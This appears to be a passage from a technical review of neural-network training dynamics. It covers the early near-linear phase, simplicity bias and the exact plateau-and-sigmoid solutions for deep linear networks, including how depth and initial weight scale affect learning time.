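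The kernel must also stay close to its initial value until time $T$. By then, the first-layer weights have moved a total distance of at most about $\sqrt{d\log d}$, or roughly $\sqrt{d\log d/w}$ for each of the $w$ neurons. This per-neuron distance goes to zero if $w$ is at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$. The gap between the network's outputs and the linear model's grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and is still small at $T$.

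Training in this phase is therefore linear in the weights as well as in the inputs. The error components with the largest eigenvalues shrink first, and these are mostly linear functions of the input. The theorem does not restrict the kernel after $T$, so the network can then leave the lazy regime and learn features.

The theorem does not guarantee that the loss falls early. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and the target is the sign of the product of two coordinates. No linear function predicts this target better than a constant, so the network makes almost no progress for all $T$ steps. The loss can also plateau again later in training. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied data with equal variance in every direction and targets that depend on only a few input directions. They conjectured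 that the learning time grows as $d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the "leap" is roughly the number of new coordinates the network has to learn at once. They proved a version of this for some targets and networks with $L = 2$, under technical assumptions about the training method, and found that training moves from saddle to saddle as the network learns the relevant coordinates.

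### How long the agreement lasts in experiments

Hu and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with $d = 50$. They trained a network of width 256 on 20,000 normally distributed inputs. Each label was the sign of the output of another network, which had five hidden neurons. The activation function was erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. For the first 1,000 steps, the losses of the network and its linear model were indistinguishable, and their outputs on individual test examples agreed closely. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. The gap between the two was smaller at larger $d$, as the theorem predicts. The width of 256 is well below $d^2 = 2{,}500$, which suggests that the width condition for training both layers is stricter than necessary.

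The second test used photographs of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The experimenters shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 192 input dimensions, and used 10,000 for training. They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of width 512 ($L = 5$) and a convolutional network of the same depth. They split the test error into a part that linear functions of the inputs can fit and a remaining nonlinear part. Both networks matched the linear model for about 1,000 steps and started to reduce the nonlinear part only after that.

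On full-size images, the agreement held well for the fully connected network but ended sooner for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This exception matters because convolutional networks are the more realistic choice for photographs.

The figure of 1,000 steps also depends on a very small learning rate, about $0.01$ divided by the norm of the kernel. Linearized training would remain stable at a rate at least a hundred times larger, where the same progress would take around ten steps. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked how long the phase lasts at practical learning rates, and later noted that the authors' reply did not answer the question. The experiments give better evidence for the order of events than for how much of a normal training run the linear phase takes up.

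### From one hidden layer to many

For deeper networks, Hu and colleagues offer an argument but no proof. The infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network of any depth depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. If all lengths are nearly equal and all inner products are nearly zero, a Taylor expansion should again leave a linear term, a constant and small corrections. They did prove a bound of this kind for the initial kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network with one convolutional layer.

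The linear term in the expansion also weakens with depth. For ReLU networks, if we apply the layer-by-layer rule of Jacot and colleagues (2018) and divide by the kernel of an input with itself, the coefficient of $\rho$ is $0.5$ at $L = 2$ and about $0.32$ at $L = 3$. It tends to zero as the depth grows and the normalized kernel flattens. A deeper network of this type would therefore need more examples relative to $d$ before the linear part stood out as clearly.

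Even a complete expansion would describe only the initial kernel at infinite width. A full proof would also have to show that a finite network's kernel starts near that one and stays near it long enough. This is doubtful when the network's width is small relative to its depth, because its initial kernel is then highly random.

The scale of the initial weights may be an even more important assumption. Multiplying all the weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network by $0.01$ divides its kernel by 10,000. After $T$ steps at the same learning rate, the linear model would be almost finished, but the network would have learned almost nothing. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyses early training from small weights without assuming any particular structure in the data. It approximates the training dynamics with a simpler function of the data that does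 not depend on the number of neurons. The extreme points of this function determine which features the network learns. This approximation does not use a fixed, nearly linear kernel.

Real data can break the conditions on the inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so much of the variance lies in a few directions and two images can be far from perpendicular. The higher powers of $\rho$ are then not negligible. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the linear phase can persist despite some of this structure, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary. Structure also affects whether early feature learning is useful. In the infinitely wide deep linear networks that Bhandarkar and Hanin studied, the features learned in one step can improve on the best-tuned initial predictor when the inputs vary strongly along a direction that also predicts the target,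 but never when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Data that best fit the theorem may therefore be a poor test of whether early changes in the features matter.

### Linear functions and simple statistics

Hu and colleagues set out to explain an experimental finding by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The experiments covered networks with standard random initial weights on several two-class problems, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. To measure how much of a network's success a linear classifier explains, they used mutual information $I(F;Y)$, the amount by which knowing the network's prediction $F$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. If $G$ is the linear classifier's prediction, the part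 that it explains is

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid G).$$

The second term is the information $F$ gives about the label once $G$ is known. Until the network became as accurate as the linear classifier, $\mu$ stayed close to $I(F;Y)$. On the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the label at the end of this phase. A comparison classifier with equally good predictions but random errors explained 31%. For this task, the experimenters had searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network at that moment, which probably raised the 80% somewhat, but the existence of such a match is still informative.

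This finding is weaker than the theorem in one respect because, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, a linear classifier can account for most of a network's correct answers even if the network's boundary between the classes is complicated. It is broader in that it covers cross-entropy loss and real images. They also found that the network kept the performance the linear classifier had accounted for, even after the network had fitted all the training data. Small convolutional networks similarly accounted for later stages in the training of an 18-layer network, though those stages were less distinct.

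Later work found a similar progression from simple to complex in the properties of the data that a network uses. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) treat the average image of each class and the correlations between pixels as the simplest properties. They built an artificial version of CIFAR-10 that had the right averages and correlations for each class but no other structure. An 18-layer convolutional network trained on these artificial images was as accurate on real test images as one trained on real images, but only for about the first 50 steps, or roughly an eighth of one pass through the data. With much more realistic artificial images, the match lasted for about 2,000 steps.

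These results are not evidence that the network is linear in its inputs. If two classes differ in their pixel correlations, the best boundary between them is usually curved. Refinetti and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a single neuron whose decision boundary is always a straight line. As it trains, it relies first on class averages, then correlations, then more complicated statistics. They conclude that learning more complex functions and using more complex statistics are related, but neither directly implies the other.

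Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed the averages and correlations of CIFAR-10 images to match those of another class. After 1,024 steps, one modern convolutional network assigned over 40% of the altered images to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing. This sensitivity faded later in training. In language models, performance on text with only realistic word-piece frequencies peaked before performance on text with realistic word-piece pairs. The fading is consistent with the retention that Nakkiran and colleagues saw, because a network can still agree with a linear classifier on real images after it has stopped responding to averages and correlations in altered ones.

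The same order appears in image generators that work by removing noise, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). Its cause is less certain. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple statistics happen to explain those patterns well.

### What deep linear networks can test

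A deep linear network is always linear in its inputs, so it cannot be a counterexample to the claim that networks first learn a linear function. But the theorem of Hu and colleagues also predicts the timing, because the network has to match a particular linear model step by step. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, that model learns every part of its linear function at the same rate from the first step.

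*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that hidden layers can dramatically change the learning dynamics of linear networks. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers linear networks with $L = 2$ as a special case because its conditions allow an activation function that leaves its input unchanged. With that activation function, the constant and the length feature vanish, and the comparison model has the kernel $2\,x\cdot x'/d$, the same fixed kernel that the previous section derived for two layers. A linear network can therefore depart from the predicted timing only if it breaks one of the theorem's conditions, and small initial weights are enough to break one.

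The two-weight network $f(x) = b\,a\,x$ illustrates the size of the effect. Under gradient flow on one example, $x = 1$ with target $1$, a model with a single weight that starts at zero halves its error by time $0.7$. If $a$ and $b$ both start at $0.01$, their product at that time is only about $0.0004$, so almost all of the error remains.

The order of learning can differ too. The comparison model's order depends only on how much the inputs vary in each direction, while deep linear networks with small initial weights learn the strongest modes of the task first. To tell these possibilities apart in a practical network, an experiment has to track the linear function during training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared every stage with one finished linear classifier, so their measure gives little information about the path. Hu and colleagues compared outputs throughout training and found that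 their networks followed the single-layer model's path, but they tested only initial weights of order one and very small learning rates.

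## Plateaus in a linear network with one hidden layer

Saxe and colleagues (2013) found an exact solution for a linear network with one hidden layer that starts from small weights, and the math is simple enough to follow by hand. Their solution includes the plateaus and sudden drops of premise 3 and gives the time of each drop.

### From two matrices to pairs of numbers

The network computes $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. Let $C = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$ be the correlation between inputs and targets, and let $\Sigma_x = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ describe how the inputs vary. Under squared loss, gradient flow gives

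$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}\big(C - W_2W_1\Sigma_x\big),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \big(C - W_2W_1\Sigma_x\big)W_1^{\top}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, so $t$ counts passes through the training set. These equations contain products of up to three weights, and nobody has a general solution.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rotates and rescales the inputs until $\Sigma_x = I$, so that the data affect training only through $C$. The network then has to learn only the modes of $C$, which have strengths $s_\alpha$ and directions $u_\alpha$ and $v_\alpha$.

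A small dataset from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, shows what the modes can mean. It has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. If each input is a 1 in the item's own position and zeros elsewhere, $C$ is the table of properties, with a 1 where an item has a property and a 0 where it doesn't. Its strongest mode has $s \approx 2.6$ and represents what the items have in common. The mode that separates animals from plants has $s \approx 1.7$. The modes that separate bird from fish and tree from flower both have $s = 1$.

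The next step is to describe the weights in terms of modes. For mode $\alpha$, let the vector $\mathbf a_\alpha = W_1v_\alpha$ hold the weights from the mode's input direction to the hidden neurons, and let $\mathbf b_\alpha = W_2^{\top}u_\alpha$ hold the weights from the hidden neurons to its output direction. The network reproduces the mode with strength $\mathbf a_\alpha\cdot\mathbf b_\alpha$, and the equation for $W_1$ becomes

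$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf a_\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - \mathbf a_\alpha\cdot\mathbf b_\alpha)\,\mathbf b_\alpha \;-\; \sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}(\mathbf a_\alpha\cdot\mathbf b_\gamma)\,\mathbf b_\gamma .$$

The equation for $\mathbf b_\alpha$ is the same with the two letters swapped. The first term lengthens the two vectors of a mode and turns them towards each other. The sum makes different modes compete for the hidden neurons by pushing their vectors apart until they are perpendicular.

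Saxe and colleagues removed the competition by choosing special initial weights. They gave each mode its own direction among the hidden neurons, perpendicular to the directions of all other modes, and placed both $\mathbf a_\alpha$ and $\mathbf b_\alpha$ along it. The dot products in the sum are then zero, and they stay zero throughout training. Each mode now depends on only two numbers, the strengths $a$ and $b$ of its two layers:

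$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

These are the equations of the two-weight network $f(x) = b\,a\,x$, with target $s$ in place of 1. A linear network with a decoupled start therefore trains as a collection of independent two-weight networks.

### The conserved quantity and the sigmoid

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2b$ gives the same right-hand side, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate and their difference $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. Saxe and colleagues traced this to a symmetry of the loss. Multiplying $a$ by any factor and dividing $b$ by the same factor doesn't change the product $ab$, so it doesn't change the loss. Noether's theorem, a result from physics, links symmetries of this kind to conserved quantities. On a plot of $a$ against $b$, the weights follow a hyperbola until they reach the curve $ab = s$.

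*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives the matrix version, in which $W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top}$ stays constant. This requires gradient flow but holds for any inputs, even without a decoupled start. Gradient descent conserves the quantity only approximately, since a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2(s-ab)^2$, which is very close to 1 when $\eta$ is small.

The strength of the mode in the network is $u = ab$. By the product rule, and because $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2+4u^2$,

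$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = \sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

The conserved quantity therefore determines which kind of training the network undergoes. If $|a^2-b^2|$ is much larger than $s$, the square root barely changes and $u$ approaches $s$ exponentially, as in the lazy two-weight example that started from $a = 100$ and $b = 0$. If $a = b$, the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

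This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows exponentially until it approaches the limit of its food supply. It implies that the ratio $u/(s-u)$ grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$. Starting from $u_0$, the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

When $u_0$ is small, this curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape: it stays close to zero, rises steeply and levels off at $s$. The network half-learns the mode, reaching $u = s/2$, at the time

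$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big).$$

Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode.

### Why the loss stays flat

The plateau occurs because each layer's gradient is the error $s-ab$ times the other layer's weight, so when $a$ and $b$ are both small, both change slowly. *Position* points out that one layer's weights also control the other's rate of change in nonlinear networks.

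If $s = 3$ and $u_0 = 0.001$, both weights start at about 0.032. The error is almost 3, but it is multiplied by the other weight, so each weight grows at only about $0.095/\tau$. A change in one weight changes the product $u = ab$ by only 0.032 times as much. Together, the changes in both weights make $u$ grow at about $0.006/\tau$. A single weight with the same error would grow 500 times as fast as $u$.

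This handicap disappears as the weights grow. At $u = 0.5$ the two-layer network learns the mode at the same rate as a single weight, and near the end of training it closes the gap six times as fast as a single weight would. The speedup comes from the factor $2u$, which is the two-weight network's tangent kernel and grows from 0.002 to 6 for this mode.

During the plateau, $u$ grows exponentially but is too small to affect the loss. Dividing $u_0$ by 1,000 therefore lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount, about $3.5\,\tau/s$. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes about $2.2\,\tau/s$ regardless of the starting point. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli prove in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2018 paper that the rise's share of the training time goes to 0 as $u_0$ goes to 0. With a single matrix, that share goes to 1 instead, because learning begins immediately.

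Plateaus occur in gradient descent with finite steps as well as in gradient flow. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with finite steps stays between two sigmoids of almost the same form if the learning rate is below $1/(2s)$. For the modes to appear strictly one after another, the learning rate must also be small compared with the gaps between their strengths.

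### Two modes, with and without a hidden layer

Direct linear regression trains a single matrix on the same data. With whitened inputs, the strength of each mode follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = s-u,\qquad u(t) = s-(s-u_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The table compares the two models on a task with one mode of strength 3 and one of strength 1. Both models start with $u_0 = 0.001$ for each mode and use the same learning rate. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps $s-u$.

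| Time | Two layers: $s=3$ | Two layers: $s=1$ | Two layers: loss | Regression: $s=3$ | Regression: $s=1$ | Regression: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| $0.5\,\tau$ | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| $1\,\tau$ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| $1.5\,\tau$ | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 2.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| $2\,\tau$ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
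| $3\,\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| $4\,\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

By time $0.5\,\tau$, regression has removed 63% of the loss and the two-layer network about 1%. The two-layer loss later drops from 3.99 to 0.81 within $0.5\,\tau$, almost entirely because of the strong mode. The network half-learns the strong mode at $1.33\,\tau$ and the weak one at $3.45\,\tau$. With $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, these times would be $2.49\,\tau$ and $6.91\,\tau$, and the loss would stay near 0.5 for a long time in between.

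In regression, both modes are half learned at $0.69\,\tau$, because the strong mode changes three times as fast as the weak one but has to change three times as much. The strength of the target therefore sets the order of learning in the two-layer network but not in regression.

Learning in stages can also make some of the network's predictions temporarily worse. In the dataset of animals and plants, the two-layer network first learns what all four items have in common, and so gives each a one-in-four chance of being able to fly. It then learns to separate animals from plants, and its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about one half, because one of the two animals can fly. The prediction returns to zero only when the network learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues (2018) compare these errors with the false beliefs that young children sometimes hold, such as that worms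 have bones. Regression never makes this kind of error, because all its modes grow in step and their contributions to the salmon's score cancel throughout training.

### Starting from random weights

The solution assumes a special start in which each mode has its own direction among the hidden neurons and $\mathbf a_\alpha = \mathbf b_\alpha$. Random initial weights meet neither condition, but the solution remains a good approximation because the weights move close to this special start during the plateau.

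While all the weights are tiny, competition between modes is negligible, and the equations for one mode reduce to $\tau\,d\mathbf a/dt = s\,\mathbf b$ and $\tau\,d\mathbf b/dt = s\,\mathbf a$. The sum $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$ grows as $e^{st/\tau}$ and the difference $\mathbf a-\mathbf b$ shrinks as $e^{-st/\tau}$, so after a while the two vectors are nearly equal. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) use this argument for single-output networks and prove that its error is at most proportional to the initial scale. Modes also compete little if the hidden layer is wide, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular.

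The same calculation gives the value to use for $u_0$. If the $w$ hidden neurons have initial weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the growing part of the two vectors has a squared length of about $w\sigma^2/2$. For a network with 100 hidden neurons and $\sigma = 0.001$, the sigmoid formula should therefore start from about $0.00005$.

Much of this early activity does not show in the loss curve. Gusev and colleagues show that, averaged over random starts, the strength of a mode during the plateau is $w\sigma^2\sinh(2st/\tau)$. At first this is proportional to $s$, so a wide enough network briefly computes the whole target at a very small scale. Later the growth becomes exponential and the strongest mode dominates the others, but the loss stays flat throughout.

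### Inputs that are not whitened

Whitening hides one way in which plain regression can learn in stages. Suppose the inputs vary by different amounts in different directions, and these directions coincide with the input directions $v_\alpha$ of the modes. If $\lambda$ is the input variance along a mode, the equations become

$$\text{regression:}\quad \tau\frac{du}{dt} = s-\lambda u,\qquad\qquad \text{two layers:}\quad \tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-\lambda u).$$

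Both models end at $u = s/\lambda$. In regression, the distance from this value shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t/\tau}$, so modes with high input variance finish much earlier than those with low variance. Advani and Saxe (2017) derive this rate for a single-layer network in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. In the two-layer network, $u$ initially grows as $e^{2st/\tau}$ regardless of the input variance, and $\lambda$ affects the half-learning time only logarithmically.

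The two models can even learn modes in opposite orders. If one mode has $\lambda = 4$ and $s = 1$, and another has $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 3$, regression half-learns the high-variance mode at $0.17\,\tau$ and the other at $0.69\,\tau$. A two-layer network with $u_0 = 0.001$ half-learns the low-variance mode first, at $1.33\,\tau$, and the high-variance mode at $2.76\,\tau$. Gidel and colleagues prove that the influence of $\lambda$ on the order disappears as the initial weights go to zero. In this limit, if time is measured in units proportional to $\ln(1/u_0)$, each mode jumps from zero to its final value at a time proportional to $1/s$, while regression learns every mode at the very start.

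A network can therefore learn some modes before others even when its training is linear. The shape of the learning curves is better evidence of nonlinear training than this order, because in linear regression every mode starts to grow immediately. Another test is to change the targets while keeping the inputs fixed, which cannot change how fast each mode is learned in linear regression.

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) studied deep linear networks with very wide hidden layers and initial weights of a standard size. They proved that these networks, like those in the kernel limit, learn fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most, regardless of the labels. They also found that convolutional networks learned images in an order highly correlated with that of linear networks. A consistent order of learning on photographs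 could therefore come largely from pixel variance, without any plateau or saddle.

The two-layer solution assumes that the inputs vary along the modes' own directions. Gidel and colleagues measured how far real datasets depart from this assumption on a scale from 0 to 1, and found about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet. Their measure of departure from whitening was about 0.7 on all three. Alignment is therefore the more realistic assumption, but the bound on the error from imperfect alignment grows with time $t$ as $e^{ct^2}$ for some constant $c$, so even a small departure could in principle cause a large error by the end of a long plateau.

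Watanabe and colleagues worked out a case in which alignment fails, and in their model the plateau remains but a slower phase of learning follows the drop. The inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others, and the target is a single linear function that depends only partly on that direction. In one simulation with 30 input dimensions, the variance was 21 along the high-variance direction and 1 along all others, and the cosine between the high-variance direction and the target was only 0.3. The correlation between inputs and target pointed almost exactly along the high-variance direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The network sat on a plateau and then learned this correlation along nearly the same sigmoid as with whitened inputs. Its weights turned towards the true target only afterwards, at a pace set by the input variance in the missing direction.

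### The simulations

Saxe and colleagues (2013) tested their formula on a larger hierarchical dataset with 32 orthogonal inputs, one for each item at the tips of a binary tree with five levels of branching. Each item had 1,000 features. To generate each feature, they drew a random value at the root and passed it down the tree, flipping it with probability 0.1 on every branch. Items whose branches split near the tips therefore share most of their features, and broad distinctions correspond to stronger modes than fine ones.

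The linear network had 32 hidden neurons and started from small random weights that were not decoupled. The experimenters used a learning rate of 0.0005 and an initial mode strength of $10^{-6}$, and they plotted seven modes, from the strongest to one of the weakest. The sigmoid formula approximated all seven reasonably well. If the features are $\pm1$ and the inputs have length 1, the expected strengths in such data range from about 81 down to about 19. The strongest mode would then be half learned after around 225 steps and the weakest after around 880, according to the formula.

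At the same learning rate, regression would take about 1,390 steps to bring every mode halfway to its final value, so a plateau does not always make a network slower overall. But regression on whitened inputs is stable at a learning rate of 1, and would then finish in one step.

Saxe and colleagues then trained a network with tanh activations on the same task. During training, they measured the component of the correlation between inputs and network outputs along each mode of the target. These components also rose one after another in sigmoids close to the predicted ones. Across 100 random starts, they compared the half-learning times with the formula and attributed the delays they found to competition between modes and to the tanh function.

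The experiment's design supports their warning that the match probably depends on the task. For small inputs, $\tanh(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so a tanh network with tiny weights is nearly linear throughout the first plateau. The task also has an exact linear solution, because a linear map can send 32 perpendicular inputs to any targets, so the tanh network never had to learn anything a linear network could not. A ReLU network would be a harder test, since ReLU has a kink at zero and does not become linear however small the weights are.

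## How further layers change the start of training

Under Premise 3, the plateaus, drops and stages of deep linear networks depend on depth, so a third or fourth layer should matter, as the second does. These further layers do affect the start of training, often by a large factor. Whether they delay it or speed it up depends mainly on the size of the initial weights.

### One equation for every depth

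Saxe and colleagues (2013) extended their decoupled start to any number of layers. They chose initial weights so that the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next. With whitened inputs, the modes then never mix. Each mode depends on $L$ numbers $a_1,\dots,a_L$, one per layer, and its strength in the network is their product $u$. Its share of the loss is $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$, so gradient flow gives

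$$\tau\frac{da_i}{dt} = (s-u)\prod_{j\ne i}a_j .$$

As with two layers, each difference $a_i^2-a_j^2$ stays constant, so positive layer strengths that start equal stay equal. If they all have the value $a$, then $u=a^L$ and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = a^{L-1}(s-a^L).$$

By the chain rule, $u$ changes $La^{L-1}$ times as fast as $a$, which leads to

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

For $L=1$ the power of $u$ is zero and the equation reduces to regression, $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$. For $L=2$ it becomes $\tau\,du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, whose solution is the sigmoid. The power of $u$ is $4/3$ for $L=3$ and approaches 2 as depth grows.

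The factor $L\,u^{2-2/L}$ is the mode's tangent kernel. In the kernel limit, depth multiplies the speed of learning by $L$ throughout training, but here it does so only when $u=1$. At $u=0.01$ the factor is 0.02 for two layers, 0.0065 for three and 0.004 for four, compared with 1 for a single matrix. The two-, three- and four-layer networks learn faster than the single matrix only once $u$ exceeds about 0.5, 0.44 and 0.40.

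### The wait near the origin

While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, the equation for one layer is approximately $\tau\,da/dt = s\,a^{L-1}$. For $L=2$ the solution is exponential growth from the initial strength $a_0$, and $a$ approaches order one after a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(1/a_0)$. For deeper networks the solution is

$$\frac{1}{a^{L-2}} = \frac{1}{a_0^{L-2}} - (L-2)\frac{s\,t}{\tau}.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero, and $a$ becomes infinite, at the time

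$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{\tau}{(L-2)\,s}\;a_0^{-(L-2)} .$$

The real network doesn't blow up, because the error $s-u$ shrinks as $u$ grows, but it leaves the neighbourhood of the origin at about this time. If $s=1$, dividing $a_0$ by ten adds $2.3\,\tau$ to the time this takes with two layers. With three layers it multiplies the time by 10, and with four by 100.

The shape of the loss around the origin explains the difference. Expanding the square gives

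$$\tfrac12\Big(s-\prod_i a_i\Big)^2 = \tfrac12 s^2 - s\prod_i a_i + \tfrac12\Big(\prod_i a_i\Big)^2 .$$

With two layers, the middle term is $-s\,a_1a_2$. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $s$ and $-s$, so the loss curves downwards along $a_1=a_2$. The gradient is then proportional to the distance from the origin, so the weights grow exponentially.

With three layers, the lowest-order term is cubic, so the Hessian at the origin is zero and the gradient near it is proportional to the square of the distance from the origin. In a network of depth $L$, the first $L-1$ derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin. Raising every layer strength from 0 to 0.1, with $s=1$, lowers the loss by about 0.01 for two layers, 0.001 for three and 0.0001 for four.

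The escape times also hold without the decoupled start. Jacot and colleagues (2021) studied random Gaussian weights multiplied by a scale $\alpha$ that goes to zero while the width stays fixed. They found that the escape time grows as $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for $L=2$ and as $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for deeper networks. They also proved that, if one mode is stronger than all the others, the network leaves the origin along a path on which it behaves like a network with a single neuron in each hidden layer. The equation for one mode is therefore a good guide to the first escape of a much larger network. For $L>3$, they proved only that the network follows this path with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out trajectories that get stuck at a saddle. They conjecture that the probability is 1.

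Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the same dependence on the initial scale for networks with one output and random Gaussian weights.

### Equal weights or an equal product

If a mode has $s=1$ and every layer starts at $a_0=0.1$, the mode reaches half its final strength after about $2.3\,\tau$ with two layers, $9.1\,\tau$ with three and $50\,\tau$ with four. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes $2.2\,\tau$, $2.0\,\tau$ and $1.8\,\tau$ respectively. Depth therefore has little effect on how long the drop in loss takes, but it makes the plateau before the drop much longer.

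This comparison holds the learning rate and the strength per layer fixed, so deeper networks also start with a smaller output, because the initial product is $u_0=a_0^L$. Fixing $u_0$ instead removes this difference and changes the results considerably. The table gives half-learning times in units of $\tau$ for $s=1$. In the last column, the learning rate is $L$ times smaller than for the single matrix.

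| Depth $L$ | $a_0=0.1$ | $u_0=0.01$ | $u_0=0.01$, learning rate divided by $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | 4.7 | 19 |
| 7 | 20,000 | 5.4 | 38 |
| 100 | $10^{96}$ | 0.95 | 95 |

With $a_0$ fixed below 1, the waiting time grows roughly exponentially with depth. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes this problem for products of single weights. Its experiments suggest that some networks with wider layers have the same difficulty.

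With $u_0$ fixed, the delay is modest, peaking at seven layers and then shrinking because the factor $L$ eventually outweighs the small power of $u$. Saxe and colleagues noted that the learning time goes to zero as depth goes to infinity, and that this result depends on gradient flow. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and the sharpness at the end of learning is $L\,s^{2-2/L}$ in units of $1/\tau$, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/L$.

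The last column of the table allows for this, and the half-learning time now rises with depth but levels off at about 103. This is the finite delay that Saxe and colleagues found for very deep networks. The delay can still be long, because in these units the extra time compared with two layers is about $s/u_0$. With $u_0=0.01$ the limit is 22 times the two-layer time, and with $u_0=0.001$ it is about 145 times.

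Saxe and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST with networks from $L=2$ to $L=99$ and hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They used decoupled starts with $u_0=0.001$ and picked the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth. The number of steps to reach a fixed training error levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell as roughly $1/L$.

### Starts without a plateau

The plateau disappears if each layer starts with a strength near 1. Suppose $s=2$ and $a_0=1$, so that $u$ starts at 1 whatever the depth. At a fixed learning rate, extra layers then speed up the start, because the initial speed is proportional to $L$. The network closes half the initial gap between $u$ and $s$ in $0.69\,\tau$ with one layer, $0.27\,\tau$ with two, $0.17\,\tau$ with three and $0.12\,\tau$ with four.

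Random orthogonal matrices give a practical way to start like this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1, and so are those of a product of such matrices. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the overall matrix $A$, gradient flow changes $A$ at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(W_L\cdots W_{k+1}\big)\big(W_L\cdots W_{k+1}\big)^{\top} G\, \big(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1\big)^{\top}\big(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1\big).$$

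With orthogonal weights, every product on either side of $G$ is the identity, so the initial rate is exactly $-L\,G$. Depth therefore acts as a learning rate, as it does in the kernel limit, but here the rule holds at finite width and only at the start of training. As an aligned mode grows from strength 1 to strength 3, the kernel triples with two layers and grows almost ninefold in a very deep network, so a network can skip the plateau without being in the lazy regime.

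In the MNIST experiments of Saxe and colleagues, learning time did not grow with depth when the initial weights were random orthogonal matrices. These learning times were indistinguishable from those after layer-by-layer pretraining, an older method that first trains each layer to reproduce its own input. With independent random weights, learning time grew with depth, even though the weights were scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector.

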